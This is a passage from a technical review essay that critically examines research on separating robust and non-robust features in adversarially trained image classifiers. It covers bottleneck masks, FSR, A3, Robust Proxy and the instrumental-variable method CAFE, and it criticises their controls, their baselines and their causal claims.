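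The regularisers also bias the visualisations towards Kim and colleagues' conclusion. A non-robust feature that people can't understand might well look like a fine-grained pattern that disappears if the image shifts by a few pixels, and frequency penalties and random transformations suppress such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues made this objection to visualisation methods in 2019, including the method of Olah and colleagues. They argued that the added rules hide features that are meaningful and predictive for standard networks.

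Adversarial training seems to contribute more to the recognisable pictures than the regularisers do. Engstrom and colleagues tried random shifts and rotations as regularisers on a standard VGG-16. The pictures improved but remained much harder to recognise than those from the adversarially trained network without any regulariser. They caution that the effects of the model are difficult to separate from those of the regulariser.

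Some non-robust features may still be comprehensible despite this evidence. Springer and colleagues propose that many of them respond to small pieces of ordinary patterns, which would make them partly recognisable even in standard networks. An adversarially trained network may also have features that look sensible to people but that an attacker can change within the budget. The 2021 pictures are compatible with this narrower claim about adversarially trained networks, but they don't refute what Ilyas and colleagues said about standard networks.

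### The missing comparisons

Kim and colleagues compare the pictures of the two parts with each other and with the picture of the whole map. As in their accuracy tests, they do not compare them with random masks of the same size. Random masks might also give recognisable pictures, since Olah and colleagues found that random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, though less often than single units. Pictures from random masks would probably show the true class more often than pictures of the non-robust part do, so it would be more useful to compare how recognisable the pictures are than which class they show.

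Kim and colleagues also split the representations of standard networks, but reported only each part's accuracy and number of channels. Ilyas and colleagues found their non-robust features in standard networks, so pictures from such networks are needed to settle the disagreement.

A fair test would also need people who don't know the expected answer. The published figures caption each picture with the class that the part predicts, and it is much easier to see a frog in a blurry green shape after reading the word "frog". Researchers could remove the captions, mix in pictures from random masks, and ask people to choose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for each picture. They could then repeat the test without regularisers. If people still recognised the non-robust parts of adversarially trained networks, this would be good evidence for the narrower claim. If they also recognised those of standard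 networks, this would cast serious doubt on Ilyas and colleagues' description.

### Pictures from two later methods

The same team published a second set of pictures in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023). They trained one small network to move a feature map towards the correct prediction and another to move it away from it, and called the results causal and counterfactual features. The pictures of causal features look like the true class. The counterfactual features of a worm fence (a zigzag wooden fence) look like a hen, with red flowers turning into a red comb, and those of a croquet ball look like a langur monkey, with people taking on the monkey's appearance.

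In these pictures, as in the 2021 ones, the features that lead to the wrong class look like a recognisable object. This is weak confirmation, because the team used the same layer and kind of visualisation, and again used adversarially trained networks. Any bias from these choices would affect both sets of pictures.

The counterfactual pictures may even weaken the earlier argument. The 2021 method keeps or removes existing channels, whereas the counterfactual features include changes that a trained network added, so the hen was not uncovered from the fence's original features. If features altered in this way can produce such a clear hen, a clear frog is not strong evidence that the 2021 split isolated a natural component of the deer's features.

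*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, by a different team (Kim, Cho and colleagues), instead uses attention maps, which are attribution heatmaps over an existing image. The method trains a small module to separate activations that support the true class from those that support a likely wrong one. For an attacked CIFAR-10 image of a horse, the map for the robust part highlights a leg. The maps for non-robust parts highlight what the team calls irrelevant cues.

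Both teams link the robust part to the true class. In the later method, this is partly a result of training, which pushes the robust part towards that class. But the module doesn't use the labels of test images, so the horse's leg can't come from the kind of label leakage that may have shaped the 2021 pictures. The leg is therefore somewhat better evidence than those pictures, although a few example images can't show how often the method works.

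The attention maps neither support nor contradict the 2021 pictures of the non-robust part, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it looks like. A patch of grass that is irrelevant to "horse" might be what the network uses to predict "deer", and feature visualisation might draw it as a deer or as an unrecognisable texture. A proper comparison would need to apply both kinds of visualisation to both splits of the same network.

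## Does acting on the non-robust part change how easily the network is fooled?

Changing the influence of the non-robust channels tests whether they make the network vulnerable. This gives stronger evidence than the accuracy tests and the pictures, which only describe what each part does on given images. If attacks work through these channels, the network should become easier to fool when their influence grows and harder to fool when it shrinks. Doing the same to other channels should have much less effect.

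Two research projects have tried acting on the non-robust part, using the 2021 masks. Both act on the loss gradient at the non-robust channels, which measures how quickly the loss changes when those channels change.

### The non-robust feature attack

The Taylor expansion in the 2021 paper suggests that more noise in the non-robust channels would push the prediction away from the true label. An attacker can't set the fitted noise levels directly, so Kim and colleagues enlarge the gradient at those channels instead. They start from the C&W loss,

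$$L_{\text{base}} = \|\delta\|_2 + c \cdot \max\Big(f_y - \max_{i \neq y} f_i,\; 0\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $f_y$ is the network's output for the true class and $c$ is a weight. (The paper prints the two outputs in the opposite order, which would reward correct predictions and is presumably a slip.) The attack then solves

$$\min_\delta \; L_{\text{base}} - \left\| i_{nr} \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{base}}}{\partial Z} \right\|_2$$

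At each step, it computes the gradient for the whole feature map, sets the entries for robust channels to zero, and measures the length of the remaining gradient. It then subtracts this length from the loss, which rewards changes that increase the length.

On CIFAR-10, the new attack cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained VGG-16 from 79.7% to 27.4%. AutoAttack cut it only to 42.0%, but under a different limit. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, while the new attack had an $L_2$ limit that the paper gives as 0.01.

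If 0.01 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, AutoAttack can make every change the new attack can, as well as changes up to 166 times longer. AutoAttack would then have missed successful attacks on at least 14.6% of the images, which is hard to believe. The limit may instead apply to something like the average squared change per pixel value. That would allow the new attack a length of about 5.5, compared with at most 1.7 for AutoAttack, and this larger allowance might explain why the new attack succeeds more often.

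C&W is a fairer baseline because Kim and colleagues ran it with the same $L_2$ limit and settings. It left accuracy at 40.3%, so adding the gradient term lowers accuracy by another 12.9 points. This comparison may still overstate the new attack's advantage, because both attacks use a fixed $c$ of 0.1, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable value. A larger $c$ would put more weight on fooling the network and less on keeping the change small, so it might lower accuracy without any mask. The paper doesn't report how large the changes from each attack were.

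### The same attack through robust channels

Kim and colleagues also enlarged the gradient at the robust channels, and tried shrinking it at each part while still attacking the image. The table shows the remaining accuracy, in percent, for networks with ordinary adversarial training.

| Network and dataset | C&W | Enlarge non-robust | Enlarge robust | Shrink non-robust | Shrink robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
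| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 35.9 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 33.3 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 12.0 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 45.5 | 17.1 | 28.9 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | 40.7 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 88.0 | 93.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 13.5 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, enlarging the non-robust gradient lowers accuracy by 12.9 points, while enlarging the robust gradient lowers it by 4.4. The 8.5-point difference may be specific to the non-robust part. For WideResNet-28-10 on SVHN, enlarging the non-robust gradient lowers accuracy by 27.3 points, of which only 2.2 may be specific to that part. For WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, enlarging the robust gradient makes the attack weaker than plain C&W.

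The paper also tests networks trained with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training, which makes 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method. Enlarging the non-robust gradient does more damage in all 18, by 0.9 to 15.5 points. The masks therefore seem to pick up some real difference between the channels.

In 17 of the 18 combinations, accuracy stays higher when the attack has to shrink the robust gradient than when it has to shrink the non-robust one. The exception is VGG-16 on SVHN with ordinary adversarial training, where the two figures are almost equal. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that attacks work mainly through non-robust channels, because an attack that has to keep the influence of those channels small should then lower accuracy the least.

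There is also reason to expect the attack to work through any set of channels, though this argument is original reasoning, not a published finding. If the loss used raw class scores, the gradient term should do almost nothing, because rectifiers, max pooling and linear layers make the scores a piecewise linear function of the feature map. The gradient is constant within each piece, so a small change to the image usually leaves it the same. The large effects in the table suggest that the loss uses probabilities, as the paper's notation also implies.

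Suppose that there are two classes, $y$ and $j$, and that a single linear layer follows the feature map, with one value per channel. For any set of channels $S$ with mask $i_S$, and any image that the network still classifies correctly, the length of the gradient is

$$\left\| i_S \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{base}}}{\partial Z} \right\|_2 = 2c\, p_y (1 - p_y)\, \big\| i_S \cdot (w_y - w_j) \big\|_2$$

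where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the weights for the two classes. Only $p_y$ depends on the image. The product $2p_y(1-p_y)$ is 0.04 when the network is 98% sure of the true class and 0.5 when the two classes are tied. Enlarging the gradient at any channels therefore moves the image towards the boundary between the classes, and shrinking it moves the image away.

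In this simple case, the choice of channels affects only the strength of the extra term, which tends to be greater for a part with more channels. That could explain why the non-robust part does more damage when the attack enlarges its gradient. But the non-robust part should then also have the larger effect when the attack shrinks its gradient, and it usually doesn't. Real networks have more classes and layers, so the formula is at best a partial explanation.

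### Perturbations that protect an image

In *Robust Proxy*, Lee and Ro (2023) add a small "robust perturbation" to an image to defend it before anyone attacks it. (Ro also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They find this perturbation by minimising a loss with three terms. The first increases the true class's lead over the other classes, the second shrinks the gradient at the non-robust channels, and the third keeps the perturbation small.

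They tested these images with a 20-step PGD attack that started from the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues improved from 46.5% to 75.3% accuracy. Networks trained with three other types of adversarial training gained between 26 and 30.7 points.

Lee and Ro fitted each perturbation to a single test image using its true label, so these figures are not a fair measure of robustness. The label can leak into the result through the pixels, as it could through the 2021 masks. The clearest sign of this is on Tiny-ImageNet, where the perturbations raised accuracy under attack from 20.2% to 48.7%. The 20.2% matches the accuracy under attack of the ResNet-18 from their main experiments, which classifies only 46.1% of clean images correctly. If this is the same network, it does better on perturbed images under attack than on clean images, so the perturbations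 must be helping it find the correct label.

It is also unclear whether the gradient term contributes anything, because Lee and Ro did not test perturbations without it. Making the network more confident in the true class would by itself give an image some protection. Earlier work achieved a similar gain without splitting the features. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) adjusted each image to keep the ordinary classification loss low even after a simulated attack, using the network's own prediction in place of the true label. It changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels, the same limit as the attacker's.

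On CIFAR-10, this raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 54.59% to 86.23% under PGD and from 51.68% to 81.70% under AutoAttack. The network's clean accuracy was 86.72%. As in Lee and Ro's experiment, the attacker treated the altered image as the original. The result shows that images can be made much harder to attack without identifying any non-robust channels. It doesn't show that the non-robust mask is useless, because the two studies used different networks and Moon and colleagues directly optimised the loss under attack.

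### One perturbation per class

Lee and Ro next fitted a single perturbation for each class, using only training images. For example, they averaged the loss and the size of the non-robust gradient over many photographs of dogs and looked for one pattern that lowered both. Adding these patterns to test images raised accuracy under PGD from 46.5% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.2% to 35.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

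This removes only part of the leak. The patterns don't depend on the test images, but the experimenters still use each test image's true class to choose which pattern to add. Lee and Ro note that the patterns contain recognisable information about their classes. If a faint dog pattern makes the network more likely to predict "dog", adding it only to photographs of dogs will raise accuracy whatever it does to the non-robust channels. A simple check would be to add the dog pattern to photographs of cats. If the pattern protects the features already in the image, the network should keep predicting "cat".

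Using the same pattern for every class would avoid the problem, but it may not work. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) tried to defend a fixed network by adding one pattern to all images. They found this ineffective and used a separate pattern for each class instead.

As evidence for the mechanism, Lee and Ro measured the gradient at the non-robust channels and found it was much smaller with the class-wise patterns. They conclude that this reduction causes the gain in robustness. However, their loss explicitly rewards a smaller gradient, and a network that becomes more confident in the true class may have smaller gradients at all its channels. They do not report the gradient at the robust channels, which would show whether the change is specific to the non-robust ones.

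### Gains that remain after training

The last step of the project, called robust proxy learning, gives a much cleaner test because nothing is added to the test images. Lee and Ro start with an adversarially trained network. For each class, they add the class-wise pattern to a random training image and record the resulting features, which they call a robust proxy. They then continue training the network, pulling the features of each class towards its own proxy and pushing them away from the others. They compute new proxies every five passes through the training data.

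For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 53.1% under PGD and from 47.0% to 48.9% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.8% to 84.5%. A WideResNet-28-10 gained 3.6 points under PGD and 1.8 under AutoAttack. These gains can't come from test labels, but they are far smaller than the 28.8 points gained by perturbing each test image.

Lee and Ro also tried other proxies for the ResNet-18:

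| Proxy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| Features of an ordinary image | 50.5% | 47.0% |
| Average of robust features | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| Features of one image with the class-wise pattern | 53.1% | 48.9% |

Ordinary images barely help, so the gain doesn't come just from grouping each class's features more tightly. Perturbed images help more, but the reason could be the true class's larger lead rather than the smaller non-robust gradient. Averaging the features removes almost all of the gain under AutoAttack. This is puzzling because Lee and Ro found that the patterns make features within a class more alike, so averaging them should make little difference. They suggest that averaging may produce a different kind of representation.

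If the training makes a network rely less on its non-robust channels, it should help most against an attack that targets them. Lee and Ro ran such an attack, again by enlarging the gradient, and the training raised accuracy only from 20.1% to 23.2%, about the same gain as under ordinary PGD. The network is still easy to fool. The training may have improved robustness in general without much reducing the network's reliance on the channels it was meant to suppress.

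A later use of the 2021 masks gave a similarly small gain. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to imitate a larger, robust one without the original training images. A generator produces substitute images, and one term of its loss pushes the non-robust part of the larger network's features towards predicting every class equally. On CIFAR-10, the small network reached 55.10% accuracy under PGD with these images and 54.03% without them. Li and colleagues did not check whether pushing a different set of channels towards equal predictions would work as well.

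### The missing comparison with random channels

None of these studies repeats its intervention on random sets with as many channels as the non-robust part. Comparing the robust and non-robust parts does not replace this control, because the two parts can contain very different numbers of channels. If every channel had the same gradient, a part with four times as many channels would have a gradient twice as long, and the extra term in the attack would be twice as strong.

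For the attack, one could draw several random sets of channels for each image and rescale the extra term to start at the same strength for every set. If the random sets also left VGG-16 with about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the masks would add nothing to the attack. If accuracy stayed close to the 40.3% of plain C&W, the attack's gain would come specifically from the non-robust channels. Robust proxy learning needs the same comparison, with new patterns and a new training run for each random set.

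Even if the non-robust channels were better attack targets than random ones, they might not be brittle. The masks depend on the true label, so the non-robust part may mainly contain channels that support other classes, which would be good targets whether or not they were brittle. One could test this by attacking the same number of channels, chosen using only the last layer's weights as those that most favour the runner-up class over the true one. If this worked as well as attacking the non-robust part, the noise fit would not be needed to explain the attack's success.

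## How do learned masks and learned corrections split a feature map?

The 2021 masks depend on the true label of every image, which makes most of the evidence about them hard to interpret. *Feature Separation and Recalibration* (FSR), a 2023 paper by Woo Jae Kim and colleagues, avoids this by training a small extra network to compute the mask from the feature map alone. This network uses labels only during training. In another 2023 method, the team behind the bottleneck split replaced masks with a network that computes a correction and adds it to the features.

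### A score for every activation

FSR is a module that sits inside a classifier, usually after the last block of convolutional layers. Both are adversarially trained together. The module's first component, the Separation Net, has three convolutional layers. It takes the feature map $f$ and returns a score $r$ for each activation, whereas the 2021 method assigns whole channels. In the usual layout of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the map has 512 channels with 4 by 4 positions each, so the Separation Net computes 8,192 scores per image.

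The simplest way to get a mask would be to give every activation with a high enough score a 1 and the rest a 0. But such a mask doesn't respond to small changes in the scores, so training by gradients can't improve it. It can also mislead attacks that follow gradients, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Kim and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of a random on-off choice:

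$$m = \frac{e^{(\log \sigma(r) + g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log \sigma(r) + g_1)/\tau} + e^{(\log(1-\sigma(r)) + g_2)/\tau}}$$

Here, $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which the team set to 0.1. Because $\log \sigma(r) - \log(1-\sigma(r))$ is simply $r$, the formula reduces to

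$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right)$$

During training, each activation's assignment depends partly on the random numbers. An activation with a score of 0.5 falls mostly in the robust part in 62% of draws. At test time, the module sets both random numbers to the same value, so they cancel and the mask is $\sigma(10r)$. Scores of 0.3 and −0.3 then give mask values of 0.95 and 0.05, so only activations with scores very close to zero are divided between the parts.

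The robust part is $m \cdot f$ and the non-robust part is $(1-m) \cdot f$. A small auxiliary classifier predicts a class from each part, and the separation loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\log p^{+}_{y} - \log p^{-}_{y'}$$

where $p^{+}_{y}$ is the probability of the true class given the robust part and $p^{-}_{y'}$ is the probability of class $y'$ given the non-robust part. The class $y'$ is the wrong class with the highest score in the network's final output. If the network mistakes an attacked dog for a cat, $y'$ is "cat". If it still predicts "dog", $y'$ is the runner-up.

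So "non-robust" here means "supports the likeliest wrong class". The loss does not compare activations before and after an attack. In the earlier example with four channels, the attack more than halved the total activation of the dog channels, but FSR would still label them robust because they support "dog". A green background that supports "frog" would be labeled non-robust, whether or not it is brittle.

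The module also divides the features of clean, unattacked images, which Kim and colleagues think is why it sometimes lowers clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 85.02% to 81.46%.

### How clean is the split?

To test the split, Kim and colleagues passed each part to the later layers in place of the full output. They also compared each part's features for attacked images with the features of clean images, and predicted the class by a vote among the labels of the five most similar clean images. The table shows both results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The same network without the module scored 44.11% under AutoAttack.

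| Features | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Robust part | 45.82% | 66.21% |
| Non-robust part | 28.39% | 54.69% |
| Non-robust part after recalibration | 44.52% | 66.34% |
| Robust part plus recalibrated part | 46.41% | 70.91% |

In FSR, the robust part is about as accurate as the whole network. In the bottleneck method's 2021 results, the robust part was far more accurate than the whole network, with accuracies near 99% under attack. The two methods differ in many ways, but this gap is what we would expect if the bottleneck method's high accuracies came from the labels used in the fit.

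The non-robust part shows more clearly than the robust part that the split is far from complete. Its training target is always a wrong class, so a perfect split would leave it with an accuracy near zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Its actual accuracy on attacked images is 28.39%, which is 62% of the robust part's accuracy. The Separation Net has sorted the activations in roughly the intended direction, but the non-robust part therefore still holds a lot of evidence for the right class.

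Some of the 28.39% may come from the soft mask, though. In a ResNet-18, average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last block, so the predicted class hardly depends on the overall strength of the features. If the mask were 0.95 everywhere, the non-robust part would be a copy of the whole map at 5% strength and would usually predict the same class. Rounding the mask to 0 or 1 at test time would show how much this matters. The team did train a version with a hard mask, but reported accuracy only for the complete network (44.26% under AutoAttack).

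The table also has no clean accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the non-robust part holds useful non-robust features. An accuracy of 80% on clean images would suggest that it does, while 30% would suggest that its features are just poor.

The Separation Net receives the whole feature map before it chooses the mask, so it could form a tentative prediction and pass it on through its choice of activations. Puli and colleagues call this problem encoding. It can't produce accuracies far above the network's own, but it could widen the gap between the two parts.

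### What recalibration adds

Earlier defences of this kind switched off the activations they judged harmful. Kim and colleagues argue that this wastes information, so FSR tries to repair the non-robust part instead. A second small network, the Recalibration Net, takes the non-robust part as input and computes an adjustment $R$:

$$\tilde{f}^{-} = f^{-} + (1-m) \cdot R(f^{-})$$

Its loss is lower when the adjusted part $\tilde{f}^{-}$ gives a correct prediction. The module then adds the robust part to $\tilde{f}^{-}$ and passes the sum to the later layers.

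Recalibration raises the accuracy of the non-robust part from 28.39% to 44.52%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the non-robust activations contain useful cues that recalibration restores. This must be partly right, because the Recalibration Net receives neither the image nor the label at test time. Any information in its output about a particular image must therefore come from the non-robust part, including the pattern of near-zero values that the mask leaves in it.

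But the Recalibration Net could supply the cues itself. Suppose a classifier mostly confuses cats with dogs. If the non-robust part points strongly to "dog", the photograph probably shows a cat, and a trained network can respond by writing typical cat features into the map. Those features would come from the Recalibration Net's weights, and the original activations would only have indicated which ones to write. The result shows that the class can be inferred from the non-robust part, but not that this part contained damaged cat features that the network repaired. Replacing every activation with the same constant before masking would help test this, because the Recalibration Net would then receive only the pattern of the mask. If accuracy stayed near 44%, the activations themselves would have contributed little.

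Removing each stage and retraining gives an idea of how much the split matters to the final network:

| Version of the network | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| No module | 44.11% |
| Separation only, keeping just the robust part | 44.96% |
| Recalibration of the whole map, without a split | 45.47% |
| Separation and recalibration | 46.41% |

Recalibrating the whole map gives 1.36 of the 2.30 points, so more than half of the gain needs no split at all.

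Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Materials*, also ran a control that is missing from the work on the 2021 masks. They replaced the learned mask with a random one, and with one that always recalibrates the lowest activations. They then measured the share of images that the network still classified correctly under all four attacks (FGSM, C&W and two lengths of PGD). The share was 48.34% with the learned mask, 46.77% with the random mask, 46.42% with the low-activation mask and 45.51% with no module. The choice of activations therefore matters, since the learned mask beat the random one by about a point and a half. This is evidence that the learned mask is useful for recalibration, but the control didn't measure whether the activations in one part are more stable than those in the other.

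The same supplement shows that robustness depends little on the definition of "non-robust". When the training target for the non-robust part was an equal probability for every class, instead of the most likely wrong class, the network scored 47.90% under the four attacks, 0.44 points less. Its clean accuracy was 85.16%, 3.7 points more. The two definitions could select quite different activations, and the gain in robustness is a weak guide to which is better.

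The measured gain also depends on the attack and on who runs the experiment. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the module added 4.65 points, about twice as much as under AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran FSR with the official code and found smaller gains. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the gains under AutoAttack were 1.64 points with ordinary adversarial training (originally 2.30), 0.52 with TRADES (originally 1.64) and 0.28 with MART (originally 2.28).

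### Amplifying and attenuating channels

Gonçalves and colleagues ran that comparison to test A3, their successor to FSR. A3 computes one mask value per channel by averaging each channel over its positions, multiplying the averages by a learned matrix and applying the same Gumbel-softmax.

A3 has no loss that assigns a class to each part. Instead, it rescales the selected channels and the other channels by different amounts. Let $s_1$ be the total size of all activations and $s_2$ the total size of those in the selected channels. The module computes

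$$f_m = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

and then attenuates the map by multiplying the selected channels by $1 - f_m$ and the others by $f_m$. An amplified version, used only in training, multiplies them by $1 + f_m$ and $2 - f_m$. One training loss penalises the network whenever the attenuated features of an attacked image predict the true class less well than the amplified features do.

The formula gives the mask no fixed meaning. If $s_1$ is 1,000 and $s_2$ is 100, then $f_m$ is 0.67, and attenuation shrinks the selected channels more than the others. If $s_2$ is only 10, then $f_m$ is 0.35, and it shrinks the others more. When Gonçalves and colleagues swapped the two factors, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 47.28% to 46.88%. We therefore can't tell from the design which channels are the harmful ones, and have to rely on tests of each part:

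| Features passed to the later layers | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Selected channels only | 32.40% | 15.13% |
| Other channels only | 85.04% | 46.55% |
| All channels, not rescaled | 85.11% | 46.72% |
| All channels, attenuated | 84.37% | 47.28% |

The gap in accuracy under attack between the two parts is wider than in FSR (15.13% against 46.55%). But the selected channels also do badly on clean images, so they are a poor match for useful non-robust features. Deleting them changes almost nothing. Accuracy under attack fell slightly, when it should have risen if attacks worked mainly through those channels. The mask seems to separate channels the network barely needs from those it relies on. Gonçalves and colleagues don't report how many channels the mask selects, so the selected part may also do badly because it is small.

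A3's headline gains deserve some caution too. It adds 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but 3.0 under AutoAttack.

### From selecting features to correcting them

A mask can only shrink or remove what is already in a feature map. Junho Kim and colleagues, who also proposed the 2021 bottleneck method, instead train a network to compute a correction and add it to the map. They call their method adversarial instrumental-variable regression, after a tool from economics.

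Economists use an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of one quantity on another when something unobserved influences both. Microsoft Research's *Adversarial machine learning and instrumental variables for flexible causal modeling* gives the example of how the price of coffee affects demand in the United States. Sellers may raise prices when they expect high demand, so high prices can go together with high demand even though they discourage buyers. The weather in Brazil can serve as the instrumental variable because it changes the cost and therefore the price of coffee without directly affecting how much coffee Americans want. If bad weather raises the price by $1 and demand then drops by 2 units, the price rise presumably caused the drop.

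In general, let $Z$ be the instrument, $T$ the treatment (the price) and $Y$ the outcome (the demand). A hypothesis model $h$ predicts the outcome from the treatment. If $h$ captures the true causal effect, the part of the outcome that it leaves unexplained should be unpredictable from the instrument:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - h(T) \mid Z\,\big] = 0$$

To fit a flexible model such as a neural network, one can turn this condition into a game. A second model, the test function $g$, searches for any pattern in $Z$ that predicts the unexplained part, while $h$ changes to remove such patterns:

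$$\min_h \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - h(T)) \cdot g(Z)\big]$$

Kim and colleagues transfer these roles to the feature map of an adversarially trained network:

| Role | Coffee example | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument $Z$ | Weather in Brazil | Change in the feature map caused by the attack, $F_{\text{adv}} - F_{\text{clean}}$ |
| Treatment $T$ | Price | Feature map of the attacked image, $F_{\text{adv}}$ |
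| Outcome $Y$ | Demand | "Causal features", which lead to the correct prediction |
| Unobserved influences | Expected demand | Possible sources of vulnerability, such as non-robust features |

Nobody can observe the causal features, so Kim and colleagues use the image's true label in place of $Y$. The test function $g$ and the hypothesis model $h$ are both small convolutional networks. The test function turns the real change $Z$ into a more harmful one, $g(Z)$, and the hypothesis model turns that into a correction, $h(g(Z))$. The method adds $g(Z)$ and $h(g(Z))$ separately to the clean feature map and runs the remaining layers on each result to get class probabilities.

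The printed objective multiplies logarithms of these probabilities and ignores every class except the true one. It therefore simplifies to a product of two ordinary classification losses (this simplification is original reasoning, not from the paper):

$$\min_h \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{CE}\big(F_{\text{clean}} + h(g(Z))\big) \cdot L_{CE}\big(F_{\text{clean}} + g(Z)\big)\Big] - \big|\mathbb{E}[Z - g(Z)]\big|^2$$

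$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy for the true label after the remaining layers. The printed version has a minus sign in front of the product, which, taken literally, would train $h$ to make predictions worse. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues assume that the product is never negative, which gives the version above.

In this form, $h$ learns to make the true class more likely, and $g$ learns to make it less likely while keeping its changes close, on average, to those of a real attack. This is a sensible way to train a network to repair features, but it looks much more like supervised training against an adversary than measuring a cause.

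After training, $F_{\text{clean}} + h(Z)$ gives the causal features and $F_{\text{clean}} + g(Z)$ the counterfactual ones. Unlike FSR's parts, they aren't parts of the attacked map. Suppose three activations are (1.0, 0.2, 0.0) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) for the attacked one. A hard mask could split the attacked values into (0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.3), which add up to (0.6, 0.5, 0.3). The hypothesis model could return a correction of (0.3, −0.1, 0), which makes the causal features (1.3, 0.1, 0.0). The first activation is then stronger than in either image, and the causal and counterfactual features need not add up to any particular map.

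Under FGSM, PGD and C&W, the causal features predicted the true class much more often than the attacked map did, and the counterfactual features did worse than the attacked map. Because the causal features contain the whole clean map, the right baseline for them is the clean map alone. For the adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.5% on clean images and 44.8% under PGD, so a hypothesis model that always returned zero would score 78.5% without using any information from the attacked features.

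The same dependence means the hypothesis model can't be used directly as a defence. Kim and colleagues point out that it needs both the clean image and its attacked version, and a real attacker wouldn't supply the clean one.

### Does the attack qualify as an instrument?

The word "causal" is justified only if $Z$ is a valid instrument. Guo, Zheng and Bühlmann (2026) list the standard conditions in *Robustness Against Weak or Invalid Instruments*: the instrument must be associated with the treatment, must not be associated with the unobserved influences, and must not affect the outcome directly. They note that data can confirm the first, but that in most studies with a single instrument, researchers have to justify the other two with outside knowledge. If those two fail in an unrestricted way, the data can't identify the causal effect. Kim and colleagues offer one test for each condition.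 The objections to these tests below are original reasoning, not published findings.

Across three networks and three datasets, the correlation between $Z$ and the treatment $T$ was between 0.7 and 0.9. Some association is almost guaranteed because $T$ is the clean map plus $Z$.

Kim and colleagues argue that adversarial training already pushes a network towards satisfying the condition above, independence from the unobserved influences, because adversarially trained networks keep some accuracy on attacked features (between 21.5% and 56.7% in their tests). But some remaining accuracy doesn't show that $Z$ is independent of anything. The attack uses the image, the true label and the network's weights to search for the most damaging change. If non-robust features are among the unobserved influences, as the paper suggests, a successful attack exploits them, so $Z$ depends on them. In the coffee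 example, this would be like someone setting the weather in Brazil based on American coffee drinkers' plans.

The test for a direct effect is the most problematic. Kim and colleagues passed $Z$ alone through the remaining layers and found an accuracy of 0.0% for every network and dataset. They conclude that $Z$ does not help predict the label. But an uninformative input would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 by chance. A score of zero means that the class predicted from $Z$ is reliably wrong, so the prediction rules out one class and therefore gives information about the label. An attack that pushes features away from the true class should produce this result.

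Another problem is that the condition concerns what $Z$ adds once the treatment is known, and passing $Z$ alone through the network doesn't measure that. Subtracting $Z$ from the attacked map recovers the clean map, which predicts the label far better than the attacked map does. This makes the condition hard to believe, though it doesn't strictly disprove it, because the formal condition also holds the outcome error fixed. The tests establish only one of the three conditions, that $Z$ is associated with the treatment. Without the other two, $h$ is better described as a learned correction than as an estimate of a cause.

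### Training with the causal features

Kim and colleagues' procedure, CAFE (for causal features), uses the corrections without needing the clean image at test time. For each training image, they search for a small change to the pixels that makes the network's prediction match the one from the causal features. During adversarial training, an extra loss then pulls the prediction for the attacked image towards the prediction for the image with this change.

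Adding CAFE to five types of adversarial training, on three networks and three datasets, raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 45 combinations, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.7% for VGG-16, from 43.0% to 46.2% for ResNet-18 and from 45.6% to 49.5% for WideResNet-34-10. These gains can't come from test labels, and their consistency is good evidence that the extra loss helps.

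These results are weaker evidence that the causal features themselves are responsible, because pulling attacked predictions towards any better prediction might have a similar effect. TRADES is a partial check because it already pulls the predictions for clean and attacked images together. CAFE still added 0.6 to 3.1 points to networks trained with TRADES, so it does something beyond matching those predictions. However, these networks lost clean accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. TRADES has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, and a stronger setting might have produced part of the same gain. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy, one of which uses the clean image's prediction as the target, would show how much the causal features contribute.

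## Can a network be trained to keep the two parts separate?

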